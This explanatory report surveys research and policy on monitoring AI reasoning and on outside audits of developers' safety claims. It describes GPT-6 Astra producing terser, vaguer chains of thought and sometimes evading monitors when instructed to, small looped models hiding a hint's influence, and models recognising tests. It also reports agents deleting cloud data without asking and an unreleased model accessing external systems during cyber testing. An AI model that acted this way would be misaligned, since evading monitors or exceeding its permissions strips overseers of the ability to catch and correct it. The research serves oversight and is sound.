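The company could send every flagged run to a second monitor and keep only the alarms that both raise. If the second monitor has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, 64 true alarms and 9,999 false ones remain. This cuts the number of alarms by 90% but loses 16 true ones. The pair's g-mean² is 0.64 × 0.99, or about 0.63, which is lower than the 0.72 for one monitor alone. When misbehaviour is rare, g-mean² can therefore rank the more practical arrangement lower. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because monitors that read the same text tend to make some of the same mistakes.

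Half of the first monitor's alarms would be real if it flagged only 80 of the 999,900 clean runs, or 0.008%. A test with 100 clean runs cannot establish a rate that low, because even if the monitor flagged none of them, its real false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. Researchers would need about 37,500 clean runs without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.008%.

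The figure of one in 10,000 is an assumption, but serious misbehaviour does seem to be rare. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, and its monitor flagged 34 of them, about one in 1,600, for serious misbehaviour such as deleting cloud data without asking. The real rate could be lower if some flags were false, or higher if the monitor missed some cases.

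### Changes during training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Some earlier research found that monitorability improved early in this training, although nobody had trained for it. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested how general this effect is. They trained two small models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, on different kinds of data for 800 steps and measured g-mean² during training. In most tests, they gave the model a hint and asked another model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, whether the chain of thought revealed the hint's influence. They left out tests where the hint changed fewer than 5% of answers.

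The table shows the gains in g-mean², averaged over both models and several subjects. The early figure is the change from the score before training to the best score in the first 300 steps, and the late figure is the further change from that peak.

| Training data | Early gain (steps 0–300) | Late gain (steps 300–800) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, code, science and instruction following | 0.15 | 0.09 |
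| Instruction following only | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics, code and science | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code only | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics only | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science only | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early, and its size depended on the data. Picking the best of several noisy measurements exaggerates the early gains somewhat, but it less easily explains the differences between kinds of data. Instruction-following tasks, which require a model to obey constraints such as a word limit, helped most, and they also helped as a final stage. When the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model on the other subjects and then on instruction following, its peak score was 0.64, compared with 0.54 without the final stage. The additional training itself might account for part of that difference.

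Performance and monitorability were only weakly correlated, and the direction of the correlation varied by model and subject. Some choices that developers might make to improve a model lowered its monitorability. Allowing the smaller model to write up to 8,192 tokens during mathematics training, instead of 4,096, slightly improved its performance but reduced its average g-mean² from 0.36 to 0.29. Its average was 0.21 when it was trained on problems it could rarely solve and 0.39 when it was trained on easy ones. On mathematics tests, the model trained on hard problems scored 0.06, which is below the score for flagging at random. A score that low is possible when a monitor hardly ever flags anything.

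Xiong and colleagues also examined the models' internals to see how much each part of the text drew on the others. In the more monitorable versions, both the reasoning and the answer drew more on the prompt, while the answer tended to draw less on the reasoning. This is a reason to doubt some of the gains, and the researchers warn of a "false sense of monitorability". The hint is in the prompt, so a model that pays more attention to the prompt might mention the hint more often even if its written reasoning has little effect on its answer.

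They checked for this by changing the conclusion of a draft chain of thought and seeing whether the model's answer changed with it. The results agreed well with g-mean² on most tasks for the larger model, but agreement varied by subject for the smaller one. The gains are therefore probably not just a product of the test, at least in the larger model. However, both models are far smaller than those developers most need to monitor.

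### Beam and GPT-6 Astra

Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Reflection compared it with GLM-5.3-Flash, another open-weight model, on the process and intervention tests. Reflection compared responses of similar length because longer chains of thought are often easier to monitor.

The results varied widely between behaviours. Beam and GLM-5.3-Flash were about equally monitorable on process tests. When the prompt claimed that an authority had endorsed a planted answer, Beam's g-mean² was about 0.90, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash. Both scored low when the monitor had to detect that a model had changed an ethical judgement to agree with the user. A monitor could also reliably detect when Beam deliberately underperformed, but GLM-5.3-Flash has no score for this because the test rarely got it to do so. A missing score can therefore be a sign of good behaviour,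 and averaging only the available scores could penalise the better-behaved model.

The results for GPT-6 Astra are more worrying. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model in September, acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to write incriminating information in its chain of thought. This is based on tests that compared monitors that saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or both.

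The monitor that saw only the chain of thought and the one that saw everything, which resembles the monitor OpenAI uses in production, both did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Much of the decline came from Astra's chains of thought being shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, but it did not close on a few tests. In one set of health questions, for example, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave reasons that seemed independent of that opinion.

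Astra's wording was sometimes vaguer too. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete within the rules, it tended to describe its workaround as a normal way to organise code, while Sol was more explicit about bypassing the rule. OpenAI does not consider this proof of deliberate concealment, but vaguer wording makes the monitor's job harder whatever the cause.

Sol was itself the monitor in these tests, and it may interpret its own style of reasoning more easily than Astra's. Results from an unrelated monitor would make the comparison more convincing. This possible bias is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because no monitor can interpret an empty chain of thought.

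OpenAI also measured how well Astra can control what it writes while it reasons. In the test, a model must solve a problem while following a rule about its chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. Lower scores are better, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it from a monitor. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, Astra sometimes succeeded, particularly at deliberate underperformance. However, a sensitive monitor that saw Astra's full record caught nearly all its attempts at sabotage.

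OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning inside ordinary text on another subject, and suggests that the risk of evasion may therefore be confined mostly to tasks that need no written reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the online forum *LessWrong*, argues that the claim that Astra cannot hide reasoning in this way is unjustified. The objection has some force, because a model that did this well would leave little for the tests to find. OpenAI's failure to detect hidden reasoning is therefore limited evidence that Astra cannot do it.

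OpenAI justified releasing Astra partly by its better behaviour. In the simulated coding tasks, the monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol, a fall of 53%. But the number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it, and OpenAI's own tests show that the detection rate has probably changed. Suppose the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and 60% of Astra's, with no false alarms. The actual numbers of serious cases would then be about 91 for Sol and 57 for Astra, a fall of 38%. Lower monitorability could explain the entire improvement only if the monitor were less than half as likely to detect Astra's misbehaviour as Sol's. That seems unlikely for conspicuous actions, because the monitor that was given only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. The improvement is therefore probably real but may be smaller than 53%.

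### Are looped models to blame?

Astra's architecture is one suspected cause of the decline. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses a looped Transformer, which runs the same layers several times for each token. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. It found that this control increased during reinforcement learning, alongside Astra's ability to solve tasks without written reasoning. It is also fairly confident that the increase did not come from significant direct pressure from grading the chain of thought.

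Outsiders can vary the number of loops in some open models, though not in Astra. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) varies the number in two small models from ByteDance's Ouro family. In most of the tests, the prompt included the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. A monitor then judged whether the chain of thought showed that the model had relied on the guess.

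Their score allows for the possibility that the model would have answered correctly anyway. Let X be 1 if the prompt contained the guess and 0 if it did not. Y is 1 if the answer was correct, and Z is 1 if the monitor concluded that the model had relied on the guess. The total effect of the guess, TE, is the difference it made to the share of correct answers:

TE = E[Y | X = 1] − E[Y | X = 0]

Here E[Y | X = 1] is the average of Y, and so the share of correct answers, when the prompt contained the guess. Dividing the total effect by that share gives R, the minimum proportion of those correct answers that the guess must have caused:

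R = TE / E[Y | X = 1]

The monitorability score compares the proportion of these answers that the monitor flagged with R, and cannot exceed 1:

Score = min(E[Z | X = 1, Y = 1] / R, 1)

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time without the guess and 80% of the time with it. The total effect is 0.6, and R is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, so at least three-quarters of the correct answers given with the guess depended on it. If the monitor flags 45% of those correct answers, the score is 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6. If it flags 75% or more, the score is 1. Wang and colleagues average the scores over questions where the total effect is positive.

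Unlike g-mean², this formula has no penalty for false alarms, so a monitor that flags everything scores 1. The score is therefore meaningful only if the monitor doesn't raise too many false alarms. Three different monitors compared on one task all agreed in over 90% of cases, which is reassuring, although monitors can agree and still be wrong. Unlike Reflection's procedure, the formula also uses the same responses to select questions and to score them. With only four responses per question, chance could make the guess look more influential than it was, which would lower the score.

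When instructed to conceal the influence of the user's guess, the models became less monitorable with additional loops on three of the eight tasks. For the smaller Ouro model, doubling the loops from four (the default) to eight lowered the monitorability score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. Scores on the other five tasks did not consistently decline. Changes in accuracy or reasoning length did not explain the pattern. In one logic puzzle, the chain of thought mentioned the user's guess 22 times with four loops, six times with six and not at all with eight, though the final answer stayed essentially the same.

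Wang and colleagues also compared a different looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. Under the same instruction to conceal, Nanbeige4.2-3B averaged 78.8%, while the others ranged from 66.2% to 79.3%. The models differ in more than looping, including in their training data, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the Ouro experiment. It still suggests that looping need not make a model unusually hard to monitor.

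The experiments support only the conclusion that extra loops can make it easier for a model to leave out an influence when someone asks it to. Neither result settles the question for Astra, because Astra is far larger than any model in the study and because running Ouro with more loops than its default is different from training a model to make full use of them. According to Fortune, several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until no one could follow their models' reasoning.

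### What the scores leave out

The largest omission from these measurements is behaviour that needs no written reasoning. Emmons and colleagues deliberately exclude easy tasks, which makes sense when judging the quality of necessary reasoning. But as fewer tasks need written reasoning, a developer would have to keep making its test questions harder. Its scores could then stay near 100% while applying to a shrinking share of what the model can do. OpenAI found that Astra could complete many more tasks without reasoning first than earlier models could. It also cites UK AISI tests suggesting that the length of task a model can complete this way may have grown about tenfold.

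Xiong and colleagues found lower monitorability on harder questions, which seems to contradict the argument that difficult tasks force a model to write out its reasoning. The likely explanation is that a hint lets the model take the answer without deriving it. Intervention tests therefore mostly measure how likely a model is to mention what influenced it, and they reveal little about how well it could hide something if it needed to write out its reasoning.

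Detection rates also depend on the monitor, not just the model being tested, although Xiong and colleagues treat monitorability as a property of the model. OpenAI traced some of the differences between Astra and Sol to the monitor's mistakes, such as misclassifying whether a user had approved an action before or after the agent took it. Scores from papers that used different monitors are therefore not comparable. A company that runs a cheaper monitor on live traffic should expect worse results than the published ones.

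Even correct detections can make a monitorability score misleading. In one test, Astra and Sol both leaked the same confidential figures, but the monitor that saw only actions caught Astra more often because Astra hid them more clumsily. OpenAI says that Astra's intent to conceal was no weaker than Sol's. If the next model were better at hiding, this part of the score would fall even if the model tried to hide things just as often.

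Most test tasks also differ from the work agents do. A typical one is an exam question with a planted hint, whereas an agent in a company might work for hours with real tools and permissions. Wang and colleagues left out agent and coding tasks, which were too hard for the open looped models. Xiong and colleagues found some evidence that results carry over between subjects, with strong correlations between science, code and general knowledge but weaker ones for mathematics. However, Beam's scores differed greatly between kinds of influence, even within exam-style questions. Anyone who wants to know whether a monitor would catch an agent misusing a password should therefore test that behaviour directly.

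Finally, a model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found much higher rates in its own scenarios, up to 50.6% when Astra reasoned at greatest length. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

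These figures count only cases in which a model wrote that it suspected a test. Reflection notes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. When Reflection audited Beam for attempts to escape control, it discarded runs in which its judge considered the model aware of the test, but this could not remove runs in which the model recognised the test and didn't say so. The problem gets worse as monitorability declines, because a model that writes less gives researchers less warning that their results may be unreliable.

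### How monitorable is enough?

Neither OpenAI nor Reflection has given a number for how monitorable a model must be. OpenAI says that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It plans to publish more about its approach, but it has not yet said what the limit is, so no one outside the company can tell how close Astra already is to it.

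Reflection rated the risk of losing control of Beam as "Limited" because it found no "material erosion" of monitorability, or of people's ability to evaluate the model and intervene in what it does. It did not define how much erosion would be material. Beam is also the company's first open-weight model, so Reflection had no earlier open-weight model to compare it with. Comparing each model only with the last could also miss a large total loss over several generations if each were slightly worse than the one before.

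A useful threshold would set separate limits for misses and false alarms, because a fixed minimum for g-mean² could accept a monitor that produces too many alarms to review. Suppose a company expects 100 bad runs in a million, can tolerate missing five of them, and has enough staff to review 1,000 alarms. It needs a monitor that catches at least 95% of bad runs and flags no more than about 0.09% of clean ones. A monitor that just meets both requirements has a g-mean² of about 0.949. One that catches 96% of bad runs but flags 1% of clean ones scores slightly higher, at 0.950, but would produce about 10,000 alarms. The right limits would depend on how much harm a missed run could do and whether anyone could reverse it.

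According to Fortune, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, has urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Such a standard would need to specify the monitor, the behaviours and the test conditions as well as the required scores. Otherwise, a developer whose model fell short could meet the standard by switching to a more capable monitor or easier tests.

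## Can outsiders check what AI developers say about safety?

An industry standard for monitorability would be little use if only developers could tell whether they met it. A developer can run its model as often as it likes, read the unedited chain of thought, inspect the parameters and ask its engineers what they changed. Customers see the model's replies, regulators mostly see documents the developer wrote, and auditors see what their contracts allow.

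UK AISI ran into this gap when it tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards that works across many requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own testing confirmed the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for cyberattacks. AISI could not properly test that version, so it had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

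### The access that each claim needs

At a minimum, evaluators can send a model prompts and read its outputs. Some also receive the unedited reasoning text. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, received both from OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, along with written answers to a questionnaire about risk. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published.

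Access to a model's activations and weights (the parameters set in training) lets an evaluator use probes and other white-box methods. Training records, internal logs and conversations with staff show how the company built and uses the model, which nobody can learn from the finished model alone.

| Developer's claim | What an outsider can do with outputs alone | What a stronger check needs |
|---|---|---|
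| We ran this test and the model passed | Repeat the test on whatever version the developer supplies | The original transcripts, with reasoning text, and records of any discarded runs |
| The model we tested is the one in use | Notice large differences in behaviour | The weights, or a proof tied to them, and deployment records |
| The safeguard is switched on | Try to get past it | The safeguard's settings and logs over time |
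| The model has no hidden aim | Find an aim that the model reveals | Reasoning text, activations, training records and staff, which may still not settle the matter |

A model's reasoning text can show that it passed a test by cheating or by recognising that it was being tested, which changes what the result means. Developers might eventually use cryptographic or numerical proofs to show which model is running without revealing its weights.

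How easily an outsider can check a safeguard depends on where it is used. Anyone can test a public chatbot's filter by attacking it, but only the developer sees the traffic through the monitor on its own agents. The hardest claim to check is that a model has no hidden aims, because it is a claim that something does not exist.

### The case against relying on behaviour

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that laws and international agreements increasingly presume evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, shows no early signs of escaping human control and has limited power to cause a catastrophe. Evaluators mostly rely on behavioural tests, including red-teaming, in which experts try to provoke bad behaviour. But a model that hides an objective throughout a test produces the same results as a model that has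 none, so passing the test cannot establish that the objective is absent, however good the test is.

The paper calls a safety claim fragile, even if it is true, when an independent party cannot reproduce the check behind it or when the evidence does not support the conclusion.

To see how widespread the problem is, Seth and Sankarapu surveyed 21 governance instruments. Seventeen date from after 2019 and come from at least 13 jurisdictions, and they included the other four for comparison. For each instrument i, they estimated A_i, the access that its evidence implicitly assumes, and V_i, the access that independent evaluators could routinely get under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. They rated both on a five-level scale, from behaviour and documents up to the model's internals. An audit gap exists wherever V_i is lower than A_i.

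The paper discusses seven instruments in detail and finds the gap in all of them. Singapore's AI Verify testing scheme comes closest to avoiding it, because part of the scheme concerns narrow properties that tests can measure. Better access could close the gap in the EU AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. The paper gives its worst rating to California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. Its predecessor, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required a third party to judge a model's safety.

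These ratings depend heavily on interpretation. Seth and Sankarapu say that SB 53 accepts test results and documents, which evaluators can often get, but they rate it poorly because they read its catastrophic-risk provisions as presuming knowledge of a model's internals. SB 53 could also be read as requiring disclosure rather than proof. They do distinguish what satisfies a law from what an outsider could verify, and they acknowledge that they checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary legal text. The paper makes a good case that laws accept weak evidence on very serious questions, but a weaker case that they demand the impossible.

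It proposes that laws state what tests and documents can establish, instead of treating them as proof of safety. It would also have laws set one standard for narrow claims, such as a limit on one capability, and another for claims that a hidden property is absent. Organisations that already test models before release would also receive evidence from inside the models.

Seth and Sankarapu describe a pilot for the last proposal. Suppose a developer claims that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. Besides the refusal rate, it would supply three kinds of evidence:

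- A linear probe would predict from the model's activations whether a prompt calls for a refusal. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, would have to be at least 0.95.
- Activation patching would disable or replace parts of the network to find those that cause the refusal. The effect on the refusal rate would have to be at least 1.5 standard deviations.
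- A comparison of the model before and after safety training would have to show that the mechanism appeared during that training.

An independent verifier would reproduce each result inside secure hardware that keeps the weights and training data confidential. It would have a fixed computing budget, such as one day on a single H100 chip, and would publish its verdict even if it could not reproduce the results.

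This would not yet work for the largest models, which matter most. Seth and Sankarapu think secure hardware can handle probes and smaller patching experiments on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not full patching on models above about 400 billion. The pilot also covers only claims that a verifier can settle with a set of test cases, such as whether a model refuses. Test cases can't settle whether a model has a hidden aim, so even a successful pilot would leave the paper's main problem unsolved. It would still show whether outsiders can reproduce evidence from inside a model at all.

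### What behavioural tests can still establish

One successful jailbreak refutes a claim that a safeguard blocks all jailbreaks, and the tester needs no access to the model's internals. Seth and Sankarapu accept this use of tests. They also consider tests sufficient for showing that a capability is present or for measuring bias, but they object to inferring from tests that something is absent.

Even there, a passed test can be some evidence that a model has no hidden aim. Suppose an evaluator puts the chance of a hidden aim at 10%, and a model without one always passes a certain test. After a pass, the estimate stays at 10% if a model with a hidden aim would always pass too, but falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.9), or about 5%, if such a model would pass only half the time. The argument that both models leave the same record therefore assumes that concealment is perfect. As models get better at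 recognising tests, that assumption becomes closer to true and a pass becomes weaker evidence.

The same arithmetic explains the interest in probes. The paper cites experiments in which probes caught 95–99% of strategically deceptive responses while flagging 1% of honest ones. If a probe that catches 95% found no deception, the estimated chance of a hidden aim would fall from 10% to about 0.6%. But that holds only if a real hidden aim produces the same internal pattern as the deception researchers staged for the experiments, and nobody has shown that it does.

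Other white-box evidence is mixed. In a blind auditing game that Seth and Sankarapu cite, teams with interpretability tools and access to data were better at finding hidden objectives than a team without data access, but some of their advantage may have come from the data. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features, have done worse than simple probes on some practical tasks.

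A developer could also train a model to produce reassuring internal evidence, and governments might then trust that evidence more than they now trust a passed test. Seth and Sankarapu consider a version of this the strongest objection to their proposal. They reply that three methods are harder to fool than one, and that if the pilot fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to prove. Their first two proposals don't depend on the pilot's outcome. Lawmakers can already specify that a passed test is evidence only about the tested conditions. That would fit the view of Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research, who says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond a test's specific settings.

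### Legal powers and voluntary promises

The European Commission can compel developers of general-purpose AI models to give it access to them. It has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on these models since August 2026. Article 92 of the Act lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through an interface or other technical means, including access to source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may use this power when a developer's documents are not enough to establish whether it complies, or to investigate systemic risks. It has no duty to examine every model, so a model may be on the European market without anyone outside the company having checked it.

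SB 53 relies on disclosure instead. Two other bills that California legislators introduced in 2025 concerned auditors. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of auditor misconduct. SB 813 proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify models, and its original text gave developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. Such a defence would encourage developers to seek an audit, but also to choose the most lenient certifier.

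At the federal level, the main arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. It includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* judges the one-page text by the standard of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, whose agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the Accord, the companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. They use "will" only for a promise to meet regularly and establish standards, so no one could show that a company had broken the rest.

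The Accord has still had some effect. OpenAI cited it in November when announcing outside assessments, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI has also called for mandatory national regulation based on what models can do, and promised to support state laws until Congress acts (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

### Evaluators inside the companies

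On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The largest difference is that a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away.

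Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team this access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is in the top tier, which has similar publication rights and much broader access.

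On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire studies models' internals. Apollo's six-person team will work at OpenAI for four months. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* report terms for Apollo that are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

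| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and monitoring records |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
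| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo can speak to |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single large reinforcement learning run, which OpenAI concedes is less than METR proposed.

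thezvi calls the assessors good choices but says the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. They have no access to the company's internal messages on Slack, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reaches a similar conclusion. The published terms support them both: an assessor who can speak only to staff chosen by the company does not have an employee's access.

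Staff may also hesitate to speak. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who were lead authors on *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an assessor.

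### What inside access has revealed so far

METR's review of Anthropic's pace of development, published on 5 November, shows what outsiders can learn from internal data. METR's researchers worked with that data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed staff, in a project separate from the embedded evaluations. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", which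 readers could not have found out from the report itself.

Outsiders still cannot check what AI developers say about safety. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster. That is a plausible reason to withhold them from the public, but a weaker reason to withhold them from a second evaluator bound by the same secrecy as METR.

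A pilot at OpenAI had stricter terms. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, from 21 July to 11 August. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the company escorted them on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive details from the summary, and the evaluators were not free to disclose the removals. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the patches. The same thing happened with GPT-5.5, and future agreements could prevent it with little extra effort by including a second visit.

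The public must trust the evaluators, so their independence matters. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it model access and free usage, which they could withdraw. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it probably depends on the companies more for access than for money. It has also been willing to criticise them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk.

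Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet.

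### Safety cases for training

Evaluators can do more with access if the developer has said exactly what it is claiming and why, which is the purpose of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) applies it to training, a stage before deployment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run to strengthen safeguards, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. A safety case written only for release would have come too late to cover that incident.

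Apollo's assignment is one example of how outsiders could check such an argument. Apollo will assess whether training gave OpenAI's models an incentive to subvert oversight, whether the models do so in demanding tests, whether any model has tried to during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. With only prompts and outputs, Apollo could answer just the question about tests. It also needs to see what the graders rewarded to judge incentives, and logs of internal use to judge whether any model attempted subversion there.

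The claims also depend on one another. A log showing no attempted subversion is weak evidence unless monitors would have caught an attempt, so GPT-6 Astra's lower monitorability weakens the claim about internal use as well as the claim about detection. Readers could easily miss that connection in a list of separate test results, but a safety case should make it explicit.

Outsiders can check a published safety case only if they can also see the evidence behind it. Transluce will receive some of OpenAI's safety-case documents during its six-week assessment, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public will have to judge much of the argument from what the assessors may report.

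### Who is responsible for internal models?

Developers use their most capable models before anyone else does, often as coding agents that can change the company's own software. OpenAI's governance framework addresses the risk that externally deployed models will circumvent oversight, but it addresses this risk for internal models only "in some cases". To check the oversight of internal models, an outsider would first need to know who carries it out.

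In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) combined developers' public safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports with legal requirements to describe a generic frontier developer. For each control, they examined who exercises it, what that person or team may do, and what information they get back. The public documents describe technical measures such as monitoring and code review in some detail, but they don't identify who is responsible for keeping access policy up to date, for assessing catastrophic risk and writing the quarterly summaries, for reporting incidents, or for pausing or restricting a model. SB 53 legally requires the risk assessments and summaries.

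The documents also name someone who can approve a model's temporary use before an audit is complete, but no one who can withdraw that approval. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may well have assigned all these jobs privately, but find that outsiders can't tell whether they have. Other analysts could divide the responsibilities differently.

Because monitoring often comes late, it matters who has the authority to stop a model. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, OpenAI monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but the review comes about 30 minutes after a session. At Anthropic, people read roughly thirty summaries a week. By the time someone sees a warning, the agent's code may already be part of the company's software. A new model can make this worse, because behaviour changes at once while the monitor's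 rules stay the same until someone updates them.

Carlucci and colleagues propose that developers publish aggregated or redacted indicators of how well their controls work, and give the complete operational data to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute. The auditor would face the same disputes over secrecy that METR has faced. But developers could now name the role that can shut down an internal model, because this would reveal no trade secret.

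## Which rules on AI could be verified, and what evidence would each need?

An auditor inside a company needs the company's consent. A government that suspects a rival of breaking an agreement has a harder problem, because the developer, its cloud provider and its chip supplier might all be helping their own state hide the violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, addresses this case. It covers rules on the models, data and code used in large-scale AI, defined as work that occupies thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. It calls the party whose compliance is in question the prover and the party that checks it the verifier.

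### Four ways to cheat

Suppose two states agree that any model trained on this scale must, before wide release, pass a test showing that it would not help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Each state declares its large computing clusters and what it runs on them. Baker and colleagues set the verifier four subgoals, each of which rules out a different way of cheating. They are chosen so that a state that satisfies all four cannot have broken the rules on a large scale.

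| Subgoal | What the verifier must establish | How a state could otherwise cheat |
|---|---|---|
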